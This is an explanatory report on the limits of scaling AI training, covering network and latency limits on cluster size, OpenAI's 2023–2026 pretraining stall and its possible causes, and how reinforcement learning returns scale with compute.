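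Finishing the same training run sooner is a harder problem. The second experiment kept the batch at 32 sequences of text and used the best division of work at each cluster size. Utilisation fell from 40% on two servers to under 15% on 32. With 32 servers there were eight chips for every sequence, and each chip had too little calculation to keep it busy while it communicated. A batch of 32 sequences is about 130,000 tokens, far smaller than in a real run, but utilisation also fell by more than 30% in tests with 512 to 2,048 chips and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

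Buying faster chips can make communication a bigger problem. The H100 can calculate 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but the links between chips in a server are only 1.5 times as fast, and those between servers twice as fast. On the same workload, utilisation fell from 60% with A100s to 41% with H100s, so the newer chip did about 2.2 times as much useful work in the same time.

### Slow and broken hardware

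Gopalan and Ali attribute much of their efficiency loss to waiting for the slowest server. If each server has a 1% chance of a delay in a given step, at least one will be late in 4% of steps with four servers and 47% with 64. In their tests, the typical variation in step time rose from 2% of the average with four servers to 22% with 64. Doubling the cluster from 32 to 64 servers increased throughput by only 41%.

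The paper's partial remedy was to make servers that finished early pause briefly before the next step, so that all reached the exchange at about the same time. With 64 servers, this cut the variation to 9% and raised throughput by 11%. The paper doesn't name the chips or the models, so it is hard to know how far these numbers apply to other clusters.

Larger clusters also have more frequent hardware failures. In Reddi's framework, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one server divided by the number of servers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If each server fails once every five years on average, the cluster has a failure about every three and a half hours.

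Developers limit the damage by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If they stop training for one minute in every 30 to save one, saving takes about 3% of the time. Each failure also destroys 15 minutes of work on average, which is another 7%, and restarting the run takes further time. These figures are illustrative, but losses like these are why a failure rate that is negligible for one server matters to a large cluster. A cluster with ten times as many servers would have failures ten times as often, so developers would have to save and recover much faster to keep the losses the same.

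### Projected limits at 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP

Testing the limits of much larger runs would require millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model. It assumes a run lasts three months and follows the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The model starts from the fact that chips have to work through both layers and training steps in order. A developer can get through the same text in fewer steps by using larger batches, but this stops helping at a certain point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best way to change the parameters. More text makes the estimate more accurate, and once it is accurate enough, further text adds little. An approximate formula for the resulting progress is

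ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + b_c/b)

ΔL is the reduction in loss from one step with a batch of b tokens, and ΔL_max is the reduction with an unlimited batch. b_c is the critical batch size, above which returns fall quickly. A batch of this size achieves half the maximum reduction per step. A batch twice as large achieves two-thirds of the maximum, so each step uses twice the compute to reduce loss by a third more.

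The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as compute to the power 1/6. With ten times as much compute, the model and its training text each become 3.2 times as large, but the critical batch size becomes only 1.5 times as large. The run then needs more than twice as many steps in the same three months, so each step has to finish in less than half the time. The developer also needs ten times as many chips, and each chip does less than half as much calculation per step.

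Smaller pieces of work require more communication relative to computation. Multiplying two k-by-k tables of numbers takes k^3 multiplications but involves only about 3k^2 numbers. Halving k cuts the multiplications to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, the chips eventually spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

In the simulation, utilisation on H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper rounds its estimate to about 10^28. Adding chips beyond that point still speeds up training, but less efficiently. Utilisation would typically fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so 16 times as many chips would do six to eight times as much work.

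Latency sets a much harder limit. Even a very small matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and sending the result across a network takes about as long again. A typical model in the paper has 100 blocks of layers, each with two large multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds each, these 400 operations take at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run allows at most about 2.2 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run can process at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters. By the 6ND rule, that is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Additional chips can't shorten the steps, so they bring no return beyond this point.

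Both limits are rough estimates. They depend on the squares of the batch size, the number of layers, the length of the run and the latency, so a threefold error in any of these changes the hard limit ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the hard limit accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100. Neither limit accounts for hardware failures, though they think developers could probably manage these even with a million chips.

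A shortage of text could limit training just as soon. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 260 trillion tokens, close to the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the effective stock of human-written text. The run at the hard limit would need almost 30 times that stock.

### Faster links, larger batches and shallower models

Better networks are the most direct way past the limits. The simulation modeled several improvements to a cluster of H100s training models that use all their parameters for every token.

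| Network | Compute at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times lower latency | 9 × 10^31 |

Fast links everywhere and a tenfold cut in latency each help much less alone than together, because removing one bottleneck soon exposes the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that assuming both may be unrealistically optimistic.

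Part of this improvement has already happened. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) points out that Nvidia's older servers connect eight chips with its fastest links, while its newer racks connect 72. A developer can therefore use tensor parallelism across many more chips before the data has to cross a slower network. Fernandez and colleagues expected larger groups like these to ease the bottleneck. Even groups of 72 are still far from the simulated cluster, in which every chip has the fastest links to every other.

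Larger batches could make a much bigger difference, but the evidence conflicts. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the best batch size grew as compute to the power 0.33. At that rate, a thousand times as much compute would make batches about ten times as large, compared with about three times for the power of 1/6. With the DeepSeek figure, utilisation in the simulation starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For a developer who has to repeat text, larger batches also bring the higher loss that Min found.

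Wider, shallower models would need fewer sequential operations. In the simplified version of the theory, halving the number of layers quadruples the compute a developer can use in a three-month run. But developers usually add layers as models grow. Among the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers increased as parameters to the power 0.27, so a model 100 times as large would have about 3.5 times as many layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a very large model would lose if it were kept shallow, so there is less evidence for this way of avoiding the limit than for faster links.

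Another option is to exchange results less often. Fernandez and colleagues recommend research on ensembles and on methods in which groups of chips train separately for a while and then average their models. The members of an ensemble don't need to communicate during training, but the small experiments by Kim and colleagues don't show that an ensemble could replace one very large model.

Developers could also train for longer. Training for six months instead of three would raise both limits fourfold. However, Epoch AI estimates that training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without them, developers would have to add chips faster or spread a run over several clusters, which would make the network problem worse.

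### How close the largest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, as reported in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). That is almost twice the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, previously the largest known run, but about a tenth of the rounded 10^28 FLOP limit and about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^28 in the simulation. If a substantial part of the total went into reinforcement learning, the pretraining run was even further below both figures.

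According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. The run used Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in the newer 72-chip racks, and the company plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. Running four times as many chips of the same speed for the same time would allow a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still below the projected limit.

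Epoch AI finds that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers starting from GPT-6 Astra's level would reach 10^28 FLOP in about a year and a half and 2 × 10^28 in a little under two years, which would be in 2028. They would reach the hard limit in about six years.

Plans for data centres point to a similar date. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site could do more than 10^28 FLOP in three months. A single site could then test the projection if its owner used all of it for one run.

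The hard limit may never matter, because a run that large would probably be too expensive. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost over $20 billion, and one at the hard limit over $20 trillion. Chips would have to become about a thousand times as cost-effective to bring the price of a run at the hard limit down to the $20 billion range.

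## OpenAI's pretraining stall of 2023 to 2025 and its end in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining progress stalled long before its clusters approached the projected network limits. For almost three years after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of its new models predicted text little better than GPT-4. Reporters began describing the problem in late 2024. OpenAI didn't publish the pretraining losses until November 2026, when they were already falling quickly again.

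### Orion, GPT-4.5 and Behemoth

The Information reported in November 2024 that Orion, which OpenAI had planned as its next big step, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was not reliably better at programming. Within days, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest model was behind schedule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from.

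The Wall Street Journal reported more details the same month. In mid-2023 OpenAI had tested a new design, but the run was so slow that a full-sized version would have taken too long and cost too much. It started another large run in 2024, then found that the training data was less varied than researchers had thought. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in compute alone.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It called the model its largest yet but did not disclose how much compute it had used. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, put the pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, which would be roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares GPT-4.5's scores with those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

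| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests and did especially well on factual questions, which depend heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. But o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, $10 for GPT-4o and $4.40 for o3-mini, though the gap in cost per answer between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini was smaller because o3-mini writes out long chains of reasoning. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, less than five months after launch, because the new GPT-4.1 performed similarly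 on many tasks at a much lower price.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, maintained that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as the company's scaling trend predicted. If so, more compute was still reducing loss as expected. The model disappointed commercially because customers could buy most of what they wanted from models that cost much less to run.

Meta had a similar disappointment with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it announced in April 2025 while still training it. The model had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some employees doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. The New York Times reported that by July Meta's new AI leaders were discussing whether to abandon it.

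Behemoth is weak evidence about returns to compute, however, because Meta did not increase compute much. Meta said it used more than 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 models. By the 6ND rule, Behemoth would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase would lower loss by about 1.5%. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed design mistakes, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to its experts.

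### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, which is private and therefore unlikely to be in training data from the web. OpenAI had used such a test for years, and GPT-4.5's developers described it in a discussion that the company released in April 2025. According to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, they reasoned that a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it. They therefore treated pretraining as a form of compression and trusted loss more than scores on particular tasks.

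GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the individual data points, losses then changed little up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased model had a lower loss still. OpenAI's losses are now below 0.8, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

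Cotra and Denain fitted one line to these losses before February 2026 and another to those after. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, so OpenAI now gains as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

From late 2022 to February 2026, the first line falls by about 0.07 in total, less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the slow period was even flatter after GPT-4 than the average suggests. The stall also makes the later acceleration look larger. If OpenAI's loss had fallen steadily from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in November 2026, it would have dropped by a little under 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is about 2.7 times that.

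Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan plotted it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both, so OpenAI is not the only developer whose losses have continued to fall. The charts can't show whose pretraining is better, because the two companies may have used different text and tokens.

### Whether pretraining had reached a limit

GPT-4.5 is the clearest evidence from the stall years that pretraining still worked. It is the only OpenAI release of the period that outsiders believe used far more pretraining compute than GPT-4, and its loss in predicting text was clearly lower than that of models released around the same time. The falls in loss in 2026 are further evidence against a limit at GPT-4's level.

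Google's experience is also evidence against a general limit on pretraining. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said the jump from the previous version was as big as any the team had seen. He was promoting a new product, but his claim concerned the same months when OpenAI's losses were still flat.

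Even so, the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) said in November 2026 that scaling was reaching its limits. That was a reasonable description of what the public could see in 2024 and 2025. If it meant that larger pretraining runs no longer reduce loss, it conflicts with the figures OpenAI published the same month. It could still be right if it meant only ordinary diminishing returns.

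It is harder to dismiss the narrower possibility that extra compute stopped helping OpenAI until researchers changed its training recipe or its supply of good text. GPT-4.5's developers said in the April 2025 discussion that data had become more of a constraint than compute. Patel and Han warn that pretraining would lose its main source of progress if synthetic data could not extend the supply. OpenAI's curve would fit if the company had solved that problem, but also if it just hadn't trained many larger models.

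### Failed training runs and catching up

*gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), gives the most detailed explanation of the timing. According to gw, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew, but no finished model benefited from either. Around March 2026 the company completed a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its spare compute to train larger models in quick succession. Outside estimates suggest that the biggest training runs last three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another run.

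Several earlier reports fit this story. SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o in May 2024. Around the same time, The Information reported that OpenAI was fixing bugs in its pretraining while developing a model called Shallotpeat, and was using the fixes in another called Garlic. The Wall Street Journal described similar trouble in its account of the slow 2023 test and the faulty data in 2024.

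A rough calculation suggests that catching up could account for the size of the fall as well. Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about 50 times GPT-4's compute. By the 2020 scaling law, a 50-fold increase takes a loss of 0.91 down to

0.91 × 50^(−0.05) = 0.75

This is very close to the 0.76 that OpenAI reports for its model with mathematical results, though the two numbers may not belong to the same model. Some of the agreement must be luck, because the exponent comes from web text and the formula has no floor. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra may also include reinforcement learning, which would make the pretraining increase smaller, and three years of better methods should have lowered the loss further. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the fall is too large for ordinary scaling to explain.

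gw presents catching up as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. That seems fair. It needs no new mechanism, and people described the failures before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the curve. Its main weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous employees or from executives with a product to sell.

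### Compute that went elsewhere

OpenAI may also have had less reason to pretrain larger models, because reinforcement learning offered a better return. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could improve its models faster by spending on the later stages of training. Raschka remembers pretraining in those years as boring work, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

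Prices suggest that OpenAI used some of its improvements in pretraining to make models cheaper to run rather than to lower their loss. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $2.50 for GPT-4o by late 2024. Part of that reduction may reflect cheaper hardware and thinner margins, but a model that matches GPT-4's loss and costs much less to run is still a technical advance, even though a chart of loss against release date wouldn't show it. By 2025 OpenAI was serving hundreds of millions of people, so it had good reason to use better methods to make smaller models.

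This explanation fits the flat stretch between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 better than it fits the whole stall, since OpenAI did pay for one very large pretraining run and, according to press accounts, attempted others. Both explanations are probably partly right. Failed runs made pretraining look expensive just as reinforcement learning began to look cheap, and GPT-4.5's sales prospects at $150 per million tokens gave OpenAI little reason to build a larger model right away.

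### AI help with the research

A more consequential possibility is that OpenAI's models had become good enough to speed up the research that produces better models. The best outside evidence is about a different company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

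Others attribute less of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour, which includes work done by AI, makes progress 46% faster, and doubling research compute as well makes progress twice as fast. METR had attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly got more done would also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half.

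The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts the explanation altogether in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On the same kind of capability index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, when AI agents could not yet do much research. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

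That argument can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, because the loss measures models before reinforcement learning. But AI help doesn't explain the start of the fall very well either. A model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 took months to train, and researchers had to choose its design and data before training began, when AI systems could contribute much less. Also, even a threefold speed-up from AI, the top of METR's range for Anthropic, is much smaller than the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss, although the two measure different things. And Lorica reports that Pachocki still expects the burst of new pretraining methods developed with AI's help to come later, possibly as early as 2027.

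AI assistance is more plausible for the later models of 2026. Patel and Han relay a point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever worked best. If AI is doing more of this work every month, the losses should keep falling quickly after OpenAI has caught up.

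### Whether the measurement is misleading

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produced 10% fewer tokens from the test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91.

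An uncorrected tokenizer change would therefore have made GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were, hiding some real progress in 2024 and exaggerating the stall. It would not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the opposite direction. Measuring loss per character would remove the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. A small sample can make scores too high or too low, but all the models had to predict the same text, so much of the error should affect them alike. A run of successive improvements is also less likely to be due to chance than a single low score.

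Ord's objection to the choice of text is more serious. Developers have emphasized code more in recent years, so newer models might have improved much faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. Raschka, who does not doubt the curve, gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining. Ivanov tested the objection on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between their tokenizers. The three losses were strongly correlated, and replacing one with another hardly changed his results.

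Ivanov concludes that the use of code doesn't matter much, but his test supports this only indirectly. The models he tested ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Larger models predict all kinds of text better, so performance on code and on other text would correlate strongly even if code had improved somewhat faster. The test also included none of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

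A further reason for doubt is that two other measures of OpenAI's progress, the capability indexes ECI and MCI, stayed on their earlier trends while the loss began to fall faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR researchers suggest that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR says the note has had less review than its usual reports. A simpler explanation could be that gains from reinforcement learning, which had raised the indexes throughout the stall, slowed in 2026 as pretraining recovered, so the indexes kept rising at the same rate.

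The tokenizer mainly casts doubt on the stall, and the emphasis on code mainly casts doubt on the recovery. Together they could make the bend in the curve look sharper than it was, but they are unlikely to have created it. The reports of trouble in 2024 and 2025 and Brockman's account of Spud don't rely on the loss data, and they put the turning point at about the same time.

### The compute figures that would settle it

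Replacing the dates on the chart with training FLOP, as Raschka would like, would require OpenAI to publish each model's pretraining compute separately from its reinforcement learning compute. Parameter and token counts would show how OpenAI divided the pretraining compute between model size and data, and a breakdown of the tokens would show how many were repeated or synthetic. It would also help to know which releases share a base model, because several points on the chart might come from a single training run. This information could help test the explanations for the stall, which predict different results.

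| Explanation | Pretraining compute from 2023 to 2025 | Loss at a given amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of the method | Rose substantially in finished models | Worse than the scaling law predicted |
| Failed or postponed runs | Rose little in finished models, with large amounts spent on abandoned ones | On the earlier curve, then better in 2026 as delayed improvements arrived together |
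| Compute redirected to reinforcement learning | Rose little, while compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly | On the earlier curve or better |
| AI speeding up research | No particular pattern | Improves faster and faster from late 2025 |
| Faulty measurement | No particular pattern | The break shrinks or disappears with other text or with loss per character |

GPT-4.5 would be the most informative single case. OpenAI has already published the model's loss, so it would only need to publish the training compute. If the loss fell on the line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the scaling law still held in early 2025, and the stall came from what OpenAI could finish or wanted to sell. If the loss was well above the line, the rumours about Orion were right and something in the training method had failed.

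The next few models will test whether catching up was the main cause of the faster decline in loss in 2026, even if OpenAI keeps its compute figures secret. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, about a year at its average rate since GPT-3.5, and nearly three years at the rate of the stall. Catching up can happen only once, so if it was the main cause, the decline should soon slow to roughly the average rate, unless OpenAI expands its training runs even faster than before.

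## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss was nearly flat. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports capability index scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 on its own index, with a 90% interval of 145 to 149, so the gap may be slightly smaller. It is still about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which score roughly 130 and 150 on Epoch AI's index.

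### Two more ways to spend compute

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, usually writing out its reasoning first, and a program checks the answers. A common method has the model attempt each problem 16 times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The four successes score 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more likely, while the twelve failures score 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

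Developers can also spend more compute each time someone uses the model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. This complements spending on RL, because RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

Companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and RL became a new focus in 2024, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Companies used little compute for RL at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

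But developers couldn't increase RL compute at will. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains why OpenAI didn't just apply more RL to its largest model. Each increase in RL takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. People also need time to design good training problems. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors as well, so it worked on a smaller model.

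### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. If the April date is right, the speedup began five months before that release, so reasoning models can't have caused it by themselves. But the date is uncertain, because it is only the best fit to a small set of data points.

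In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best overall fit on three measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not emphasised these conditions in RL. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

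The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. The benefit of reasoning varies even among tests with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures this benefit as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the benefit was four times as large on a mock mathematics contest as on graduate-level science questions, and on some tasks there was probably almost none.

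These results fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that OpenAI and Anthropic each got a one-time boost from RL, about a year apart. Both companies could increase RL compute very quickly because they had used so little before. Whether the faster pace lasts depends on how much more RL helps once a company already spends a lot on it.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to measure how RL returns change with compute. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

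R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after RL with compute C, and R0 is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The table gives an example with R0 = 0.3, A = 0.7, B = 1 and Cmid = 1.

| RL compute | Share of correct answers | Gain from the latest tenfold increase |
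|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

A developer who stopped at 10 units would have seen two equal gains in a row. Extending that trend in a straight line to 100 units would give a forecast of about 0.83, well above the ceiling of 0.70.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and its forecast closely matched the result at 100,000 GPU-hours. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling at about 0.02.

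They also compared many versions of the training method. Some changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Change to the training method | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for turning rewards into parameter changes | Raises the ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Raises the ceiling but slows early progress |
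| Room for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Raises the ceiling but slows early progress |
| A larger model | Raises the ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while training continues, so that fewer chips wait | Speeds the approach |
| Different ways to scale rewards or average over attempts | Mostly affects speed |

A developer could easily mistake a numerical error for the limit of what RL can achieve. One group of chips generates the model's attempts and another trains the model. The two groups run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. A developer whose model levelled off at 0.52 might have concluded that more RL could not improve it, when storing some numbers with more digits would have fixed the problem.

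The improvements overlap, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed one at a time from their final recipe, the ceiling hardly changed and the main effect was slower training. For example, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, but it still helped a larger one.

Larger batches and longer reasoning both look worse in short experiments and better in long ones, so a developer who relies on short experiments can choose a method with lower maximum performance. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2020, when they used results from small models and misjudged how to divide compute between model size and training data. Fitting a curve to performance as compute increases reduces this risk, but the run must be long enough to show where the curve bends.

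The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000 problems. Khatri and colleagues did not measure how the ceiling changes when a developer supplies harder or more varied problems.

### Straight lines within ordinary budgets

Most RL runs end before the curve flattens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore used a simpler formula:

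R = R_ref + b × log10(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of RL compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to the score.

Shen and colleagues studied how pretraining affects b by training small models on records of chess games and then using RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the model with the lower pretraining loss nearly always scored higher after the same amount of RL. More pretraining text also increased the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. The pattern held when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text.

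The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. With a small budget, continuing pretraining worked better, because a weak model rarely finds a correct solution for RL to reward.

These results suggest that RL is more a way to get additional value from pretraining than a replacement for it. If they apply to the largest models, OpenAI's stall in pretraining also limited its returns to RL, and the lower pretraining losses of 2026 should improve those returns. But the largest model in the study had a billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

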